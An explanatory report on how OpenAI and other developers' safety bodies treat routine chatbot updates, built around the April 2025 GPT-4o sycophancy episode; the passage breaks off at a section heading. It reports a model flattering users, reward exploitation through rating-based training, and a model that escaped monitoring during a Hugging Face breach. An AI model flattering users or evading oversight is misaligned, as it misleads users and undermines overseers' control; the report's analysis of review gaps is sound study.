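# Do frontier AI developers' safety bodies review routine chatbot updates?

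## What a routine update is, and what it means for a safety body to review one

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and their chatbots are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three have senior people whose job includes judging whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board safety committee, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Google DeepMind has safety councils. Between launches of new models, developers keep changing the chatbots people already use by rewriting their instructions, adjusting their personality, or training the existing model a little further.

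An update to a chatbot is routine if the developer does not present it as a new flagship model. After one such update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered users so noticeably that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The episode is the reason to ask whether senior safety bodies review routine updates.

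### How a chatbot changes after launch

The fastest change is to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, which can be edited without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* documentation page, the text gives Claude up-to-date information, such as which Anthropic products exist, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it periodically. The changes apply to Claude's apps but not to outside software that calls the model directly, so the same model can behave differently in each.

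OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the GPT-4o episode, gives an idea of how quickly a chatbot can be changed. Staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

A prompt edit can be trivial, or it can change a chatbot's whole manner. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log of changes, lists both kinds. In May 2025 the company edited GPT-4o's instructions so that it would call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. On 22 January 2026 a "Personality System Prompt Update" made GPT-5.2 Instant, the quick-answering version of that model, more conversational by default. A prompt edit can also affect how well a model performs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from a coding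 tool, where prompt edits work the same way as in a chatbot. On 16 April 2026 the company added a line asking for shorter answers, and it removed the line four days later because broader testing had shown a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Default settings, such as how long a model reasons before it answers and which of several models receives a question, can change just as quickly. In January 2026 OpenAI cut the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster replies. The change accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too, which people choose for more careful work, and OpenAI didn't restore it until 4 February, more than three weeks later. Routing can fail more abruptly, as it did in August 2025 while the underlying models stayed the same. The day after GPT-5 launched that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the automatic switcher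 between models had broken for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Post-training follows a model's initial training on large text collections and shapes how the model answers, including its tone. OpenAI describes two steps. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights determine the resulting behaviour. Teams often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate. Combining them is risky because adjustments that look harmless alone can interact.

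An update made this way takes longer to prepare than a prompt edit, but such updates can still be frequent. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's log for 2026 lists a change to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February, its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on 3 March, and a further revision on 16 March to stop the new model from ending its answers with teasers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes Altman on the February change: "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better."

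Small changes can have unplanned effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. A developer may also be unable to describe its own update. In August 2024, OpenAI told users that a revised GPT-4o was "not a new frontier-class model" and that people tended to prefer it, but that explaining exactly how its responses differed was still a research problem.

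Replacing a chatbot's model with a new one usually takes longer to prepare than any other change. It is also usually the most sweeping change, because knowledge, ability and manner can all shift at once. The switch itself is quick. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that GPT-6 began reaching paying users in ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab on 7 October 2026, with free users to follow from the next day. Users may not be given a choice. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

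A new flagship model is not a routine update, but the distinction depends partly on what the developer calls a release. GPT-5.3 Instant had a new version number, yet OpenAI headed its log entry "Update" and described it mainly as an improvement in tone, relevance and conversational flow. When OpenAI launched o3-pro under its own name in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing system card for o3 (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests), saying that the underlying model was the same. For many entries in the log, OpenAI does not specify whether it changed the prompt or the model, so an outsider can see that the tone has changed without knowing which internal process the change went through.

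### Safety frameworks, triggers and review bodies

The senior bodies mostly work under a safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

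In a typical framework, the company picks a danger, such as a model helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious enough to need stronger safeguards, and tests models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must protect it better against theft and misuse, and holds it back if those protections are not ready. METR found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of the twelve policies.

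This process starts when a condition called a trigger is met. The trigger might be the planned launch of a new model, a measured jump in performance, or the passing of a set period since the last assessment. If a change meets no trigger, the developer can ship it without breaking the policy.

The review body is the committee or officer that the policy names to assess or approve a release. Its powers vary. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from across the company, makes recommendations on safeguards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. So "review" can mean that a group gave advice that others were free to reject.

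OpenAI has given the most explicit explanation of why companies built these policies around weapons and cyberattacks. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (roughly, something AI adds to dangers that already exist) and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion explains much of this focus. Withdrawing a model can't recall a pathogen it helped to design, so the check has to come before release. Measurability also matters, because a threshold is of little use without a test that shows when a model has reached it.

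Flattery fits these criteria badly. Its effects occur over many conversations, it is hard to score, and a developer can roll the model back. These are fair reasons to treat it differently from bioweapons, but weaker reasons to review it less carefully. A rollback does not undo what people have already done on the model's advice, and OpenAI connected the April 2025 behaviour with concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

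The frameworks cover different risks. Those in METR's comparison focus mainly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but Google DeepMind also listed harmful manipulation, the chipmaker NVIDIA listed persuasion and manipulation, and the Canadian developer Cohere included outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework to handle it through other rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation and was written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

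### Four questions for every case

Asking whether a company reviewed an update is too broad, because an update can go unexamined at several points. Four narrower questions distinguish these points.

Whether an update gets reviewed depends partly on what triggers a review. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI explained that it checked "potentially frontier models" for severe harms such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, so somebody has to decide before the check whether an update counts as one. It also matters which earlier model the update is compared with. Five modest updates in a row may each look negligible compared with the version before, even though the fifth differs a lot from the last model that anyone assessed in full. OpenAI has also noted that it can now improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs", so the start of a big training run is a poor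 signal that something important has changed.

*Does the body review ordinary behaviour?* A safety committee can review an update only for risks involving weapons, hacking and the automation of research. Its approval would not show whether the chatbot had started to flatter people. Another team may have examined the chatbot's tone, but its authority to object may vary.

*Can the body stop a release on qualitative evidence?* Developers have numbers from automated tests and from A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. They also have the judgment of people who have spent hours talking to the model, an exercise OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". A launch-blocking problem is one that is meant to stop a release until someone resolves it. If a policy defines such problems only by thresholds and scores, a tester who thinks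 the model has become unpleasantly eager has no way to report that as launch-blocking. Even a body with the power to act on such a report may never receive it.

The evidence on whether a safety body reviews routine updates may be a written rule, which records what a company has undertaken to do, or a documented case, which records what it did once. There may also be no evidence. The wording of a rule often leaves room for interpretation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI stated that models need a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to the public, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This means determinations can go to the group, but it doesn't establish that the group has ever reviewed a change of tone in ChatGPT.

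A company may have reviewed an update even if its public documents don't mention a review. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, and announced the change in a short log entry. On 27 October it published the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which disclosed that more than 170 mental health experts had worked on the effort and that undesirable responses had fallen by 65–80%. This evidence of testing therefore became public more than three weeks after the update, and it does not show that a senior body approved the change.

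Some changes leave little public record. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core system prompt that applies to some chats with web search turned off. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle. These gaps are not evidence that a review did or did not happen.

### A test case: the warmer update

Because real updates differ in so many ways, it is easier to compare companies by applying their rules to the same hypothetical update.

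Suppose a developer gives an existing chatbot further post-training to make it warmer. The developer keeps the product's name and does not present the result as a new flagship. It measures the new version at 1.2 times the effective compute of the last model it assessed in full, and ships it 60 days after that assessment. In A/B tests, users like the warmer version. Two of the company's testers say it feels wrong but cannot point to a failed test.

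Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. A figure of 1.2 means that the new version performs about as well as if the developer had trained the earlier model with 20% more computation, whatever the actual source of the gain. OpenAI's log entries for changes of tone give no such figure, so the 1.2 is an assumption, as is the interval. The example includes both because a trigger can depend on the size of an improvement or on the time since the last assessment. It includes the testers' complaint to examine what happens to a concern that no metric supports.

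The product is realistic. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default and more conversational", and the log for early 2026 shows that the company changed the manner of GPT-5.2 Instant twice in three weeks, so sixty days is not hurried by comparison. The method of delivery is the detail most likely to affect the outcome. A developer could try for much the same warmth by adding a few sentences to the system prompt instead of training a new model. Users might notice little difference, but with the prompt change there would be no newly trained model to assess.

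## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board safety committee

Under OpenAI's written rules, the warmer update would probably not go to its Safety Advisory Group. The group works under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last revised on 15 April 2025, and assesses models that may have reached a dangerous new level of ability. A change of tone rarely raises that possibility. If the update did reach the group, its members would check whether the model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Flattery could come up only when OpenAI relies on a dangerous model's good behaviour as a safeguard.

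### Which changes the framework covers

An update does not escape the framework merely because it is an update. OpenAI applies the rules to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and the protections against each. OpenAI gives four examples of what the rules cover:

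- every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant ones that only OpenAI's staff use
- any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that leaves its earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable"
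- incremental updates, and distilled models (smaller models that learn to imitate larger ones), "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

The line on incremental updates fits a routine chatbot update best, but it covers only updates whose abilities have grown more than OpenAI expected. A footnote covers smaller changes to models that have not crossed a High threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two danger levels. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes (trains further on selected examples) or compresses such a model, the new version will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe it is significantly more capable.

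OpenAI's requirement for capability tests is somewhat circular. It applies to every covered model, and an incremental update becomes covered if its capability has jumped unexpectedly, so someone must suspect or measure the jump before the requirement applies. OpenAI may well test its updates anyway, but the framework does not oblige it to test all of them. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, but OpenAI does not specify who must refer them, and a product team that is sure its update is minor will not see any ambiguity to report.

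The provision on deployment conditions covers changes in how a model is made available. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which let others run it themselves) and adding significant new features. Each can make the same model more useful to an attacker. A system prompt change that connected a chatbot to a powerful new tool might also count, but adding a few sentences asking for warmth would hardly make an earlier report on bioweapons inapplicable.

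OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the framework, had a more concrete trigger. The company promised to run evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, also had to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board. The 2025 version contains neither the doubling threshold nor the monthly report, though it explicitly mentions incremental updates, which the first version did not. Its trigger is also harder to check, because an outsider who knew the figures could have told whether effective compute had doubled, but only OpenAI knows what increase in capability it expected.

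### What the group looks for

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability that could lead to such harm. A model that reaches the High threshold in any category needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them even during development.

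| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
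| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model can fully automate AI research and development |

OpenAI also studies five "Research Categories", including a model's ability to replicate itself and its tendency to deliberately underperform on tests. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results of periodic reviews of these areas. None of the five concerns a chatbot's tone or its effect on a user's state of mind.

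Persuasion is no longer a tracked category, but it was one of four in the 2023 version, which defined four levels of risk for it. A model at the Low level was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one at Medium matched typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. A model at High had the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and one at Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI committed not to deploy any model that remained above Medium after safety measures, so a persuasion score could, in principle, have stopped a release.

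One sample test from 2023 came fairly close to the concern about companionable chatbots. It compared how a long-running conversation with a digital "friend" affected people's political beliefs when the friend was a model and when it was a person. The test was part of an illustrative scorecard with placeholder results, so it shows only what OpenAI was considering measuring. Even a real version might have missed flattery, because a sycophantic model tends to confirm people's beliefs rather than change them. Still, keeping the persuasion category would have given the Safety Advisory Group a reason to hear regularly from staff who studied a model's psychological influence.

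When OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, it argued that the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It chose to address them through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also promised to keep studying "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that in October 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care, and acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. The Model Spec can help the people who train a model, but it doesn't by itself make a committee responsible for checking each update against it.

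Flattery could matter to the group in one narrow case, which appears in an appendix to the 2025 framework. If a model has reached a High threshold, OpenAI may need to show that the model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. One way is to argue that the model reliably follows instructions, using evidence from large-scale use or realistic testing. OpenAI lists "lying to the user to appease them" as an example of evidence against that argument. Serious sycophancy could therefore weaken the safety argument for a dangerous model. But OpenAI describes the appendix as illustrative, and it would count the flattery as a sign that the model was unreliable, without separately weighing the harm to the user.

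### From test results to a decision

For a covered model, the process starts with automated tests that OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The tests are meant to find the most that a determined adversary could get out of the model, so staff run it at its highest settings and use a version that almost never refuses the dangerous requests in the test. That may not be the version users receive, and its tone is irrelevant to the tests' purpose.

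Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might involve laboratory studies, outside evaluators or experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the group can weigh expert opinion as well as the scores, but only in deciding whether the model has a dangerous capability.

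If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The group assesses whether the planned protections reduce the risk enough. It can then recommend deployment, request more testing of the protections, or propose stronger protections or different release conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person they designate. Leadership decides whether to deploy and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. In 2023 OpenAI intended to consult the board on these appointments, but the 2025 text does not mention consultation. Both versions allow leadership to act without the group, which cannot "filibuster".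 The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, but the power to reverse them belongs to the full board.

Formally, the Safety Advisory Group is an expert adviser to the person who appoints it. Leadership may still follow its advice, and a chief executive who overrode a clear warning would have to answer to the board.

There is little public evidence of how often these reviews happen for small changes. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions internally and lets employees request a summary, subject to some limits, but it promises public disclosure only for "major deployments". When it revised the framework, OpenAI listed the releases for which it had published findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. All were new models or products. The list doesn't include any of the later updates to GPT-4o, which the group may or may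 not have reviewed privately.

### Automated tests and the warmer update

OpenAI introduced the automated tests partly because it was releasing improved models more often. A laboratory study of whether a model helps novices handle a pathogen takes too much time and money to repeat for every revision of a chatbot. Automated tests are much easier to repeat, so OpenAI plans to rely on them for frequent checks and to use occasional deep dives to find out whether the tests still measure the right things.

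Indicative thresholds could help catch gradual change across several small updates, because each threshold is a fixed score that every update must stay below. If OpenAI ran the full set of tests on every update, it would also notice unexpected jumps, even if no one suspected them beforehand. But the framework requires the tests only for covered models. And because the tests are proxies for the three tracked categories, an update could pass all of them and still be very sycophantic.

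The warmer update from the test case would most likely fall outside the framework. Its effective compute is 1.2 times that of the last fully assessed model. The 2025 framework sets no compute threshold, and if the developer had planned an improvement of that size, it would be hard to call it "unexpectedly significant". The increase would also have been well short of the doubling OpenAI specified in 2023, although a strict reader might have called it a "non-trivial capability change". The framework has no timetable for reassessing a model, so the 60 days make no difference.

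What OpenAI calls a model might affect whether it is covered. OpenAI covers "every frontier model" that it plans to deploy externally, but it gives o1 and o3 as examples and does not define the term. The same weights would fit this category if the company presented them as a new frontier model, but if it presented them as an improvement to an existing chatbot, they would have to qualify as an incremental update with a surprising gain in capability.

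The answer could change if the chatbot's model had already crossed a High threshold, because the footnote that exempts most fine-tuned versions applies only to models below that level. OpenAI would have to consider whether the existing Safeguards Report still covered the update. If the extra training made the chatbot so eager to please that it refused fewer dangerous requests, the protections would no longer work as the report describes. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence of that, and the Safety Advisory Group would then have grounds to examine how the chatbot's warmth affects its refusals.

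None of this helps the two testers who think the new version feels wrong. Their complaint is about the chatbot's manner, which the Capabilities Report does not cover unless it affects the interpretation of a capability test. The framework also does not use the favourable A/B results. If the developer produced the same warmth with a system prompt, the case for a review would be even weaker, since the model's underlying abilities would be unchanged.

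### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, is broader. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. That is a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths. The newer document's risk categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

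OpenAI treats harmful manipulation more tentatively than it treated the similar-sounding persuasion category in 2023. It defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. Manipulation lacks the three tiers of increasing danger that each of the other three categories has, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". Unlike for the other categories, the company does not currently estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It believes that monitoring after deployment may address these risks better than testing beforehand.

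That argument makes sense for a propaganda campaign, where the danger depends on who is using the model, for what purpose and on what scale. A laboratory test of the model alone would miss most of that danger. The argument is less convincing for flattery, because testers can see it in the model's answers before anyone outside the company does. It is also doubtful that flattery without a strategic purpose fits OpenAI's definition.

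Under the document, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks. Outside experts may assist the group, and it can propose changes to the document. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how deployment decisions work, so the group gains no new power to block a release.

For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI produces a Model Report on the risks and safeguards. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, it will reassess them and update the report as appropriate. One of its examples of such grounds is that a model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training". For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It will not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities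 have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

OpenAI "may from time to time" also run quicker evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model, to see whether the model needs new protections or its report needs an update. This is the most relevant provision in either document for the warmer update, because it fits further training of an existing model and does not depend on a surprising jump in capability. But "may" makes the evaluation optional, and OpenAI does not mention sending the result to the Safety Advisory Group. The six-month check would not be due after 60 days. Even if it were, it would concern the report and could leave the chatbot unchanged.

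### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the revision to the involvement of OpenAI models in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the company as already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

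The new version of the Preparedness Framework does not appear to have been public by 18 November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, judged the model against the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its November post on safety reviews also mentioned possible oversight by the board committee. The April 2025 version therefore remains the latest public statement of what triggers a review under the Preparedness Framework.

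The sequence also shows that the framework is flexible in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached a Critical level, but it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 with the update still unfinished. OpenAI did describe extra safeguards for Astra, which it had added through separate announcements without changing the main document.

OpenAI's disclosures so far are mostly about containing powerful models during training and internal use. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The monitoring system checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. An update that made such a model warmer could come under this monitoring if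 its training involved tools, but the system would not check for excessive praise.

The Hugging Face breach is relevant to the trigger for routine updates. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The rule on incremental updates depends on the same kind of judgment, because somebody has to decide whether an update might be more capable than expected. A mistake about a change of tone would usually do far less harm, but the breach is a reason not to rely only on a developer's expectations when choosing what to test.

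### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The reviews also depend on the people who run the tests and write the reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on 18 August. The spokesperson said that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

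In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists around them. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, whereas OpenAI pointed to one executive who receives all the work. Neither account establishes whether the quality of testing has changed.

For routine updates, how OpenAI divides the subjects matters more than the team's name. The areas in OpenAI's statement exactly match the three tracked categories, and OpenAI mentions no equivalent leader for manipulation or users' emotional well-being. Other staff may well do that work. The 2025 framework does not settle the matter, because it assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board committee but no longer gives the Preparedness team the monthly reporting duty it had in 2023.

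### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the board safety committee in May 2024. Its original task was to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions as models reached each new level of capability. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with Zico Kolter as chair. Its job was to oversee "critical safety and security measures related to model development and deployment".

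That wording could include a chatbot update. OpenAI (2025) later described the committee's role more narrowly, writing in a February 2025 progress report on its voluntary commitments that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases". This describes the committee's usual work but does not forbid it from looking at anything smaller. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and OpenAI does not restrict those powers to major releases. If the committee objected to a decision, it would need the full board to reverse it.

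The board's safety committee can review only the updates it hears about. If an update is not a covered deployment, the framework does not call for a Capabilities Report, a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or a formal decision by leadership, so the committee would have to learn of the update some other way and ask about it. Under the 2023 framework, the board was to receive appropriate documentation without having to ask. Under the 2025 version, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand information "as necessary". Part-time directors could not sensibly approve every change to a system prompt, but OpenAI has not published a rule for which changes below a major release the committee should see.

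### The earlier Deployment Safety Board

Disagreement over which improvements need review predates the Preparedness Framework. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that in the winter of 2022 he told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. According to Hagey, Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

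Hagey also describes a later episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, a revised version of GPT-4. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department did not think the model needed to go through the joint board. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied saying so. These accounts come largely from people who were in conflict with Altman: Toner voted to remove him in November 2023, and Murati had supplied some of the complaints against him. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group now makes the final decision on whether the framework's rules cover an ambiguous case. This is clearer than relying on an executive's recollection of legal advice, though someone still has to bring the case to the group.

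## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nine days after OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. None of the checks that could have blocked the update measured flattery. Some staff who had talked to the new version thought something was wrong with it, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI described the decision in detail on 2 May 2025, and two New York Times reporters later reconstructed it from interviews. Neither account names the person who approved the release or mentions the Safety Advisory Group.

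### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI's release log lists updates to GPT-4o in August, September and November 2024 and in January and March 2025. These are probably the five major updates that OpenAI counted in its account. They often changed both the model's abilities and its manner. The January update, for instance, brought more recent knowledge, better image analysis and more emoji. According to its log entry, the update of 25 April 2025 likewise combined better problem-solving in science and mathematics, an adjustment to when the model saved memories about a user, and "subtle changes" that would make its answers more proactive.

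The April update combined several candidate improvements, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A new reward dilutes the older ones, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

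The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) offers a more specific explanation in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and rewarded GPT-4o for answers with a high predicted rating. He thinks this reward was too easy to exploit, since training with several rewards tends to improve whichever is easiest to satisfy. He also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer, as users do when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

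The diagnosis, which OpenAI called an "early assessment", is still tentative, and it isn't clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described such ratings as an ordinary part of training and said its mistake was focusing too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it described the signal from these ratings as an addition. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

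### The checks before launch

OpenAI listed the checks it used at the time, which differed in what they measured and in whether a bad result could stop a release.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI does not describe them as blocking |
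| Vibe checks | The impressions of experts who had spent significant time talking to the model | No, judging by what happened in April |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes, although OpenAI used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress |
| Frontier-risk tests | Whether the model could help cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a bioweapon | Apparently yes, but only for "potentially frontier models" |
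| Red teaming | Attempts by staff and outsiders to make the model misbehave | Apparently yes, but only for frontier models and risky new kinds of product |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | OpenAI does not describe them as blocking, and good results counted in favour of a launch |

OpenAI uses the word "blocking" only in describing the safety evaluations, but it lists frontier-risk tests and red teaming under the same heading, so a bad result in either could presumably stop a release too. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it ran either on the April update. The framework's condition for reviewing an incremental update is that it is more capable than expected. Somebody could have asked whether the April update met that condition, since it was meant to improve scientific and mathematical problem-solving as well as tone. But any frontier-risk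 tests would have been about weapons and hacking.

The safety evaluations missed the problem largely because most of them assumed that the user was trying to misuse the model, and tested whether it refused. A sycophantic model can harm well-meaning users, often by giving them answers they enjoy. OpenAI did test how its models responded to questions about suicide and health, but a model could pass those tests and still praise a terrible business plan.

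The offline evaluations covered behaviour, and the results "generally looked good", but no test in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and a model's tendency to mirror its user, but had not yet made their work part of the process. The company knew enough to write a sycophancy test, since its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a reconstruction for The New York Times, notes that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

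The favourable A/B test results gave little independent evidence that the model had improved, because they included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also partly used to train the update. If flattery earns better ratings, a model trained on those ratings can learn to flatter and then do well in the tests. The tests were also too short to show how people would feel about constant praise after several weeks. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

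### The testers' objection

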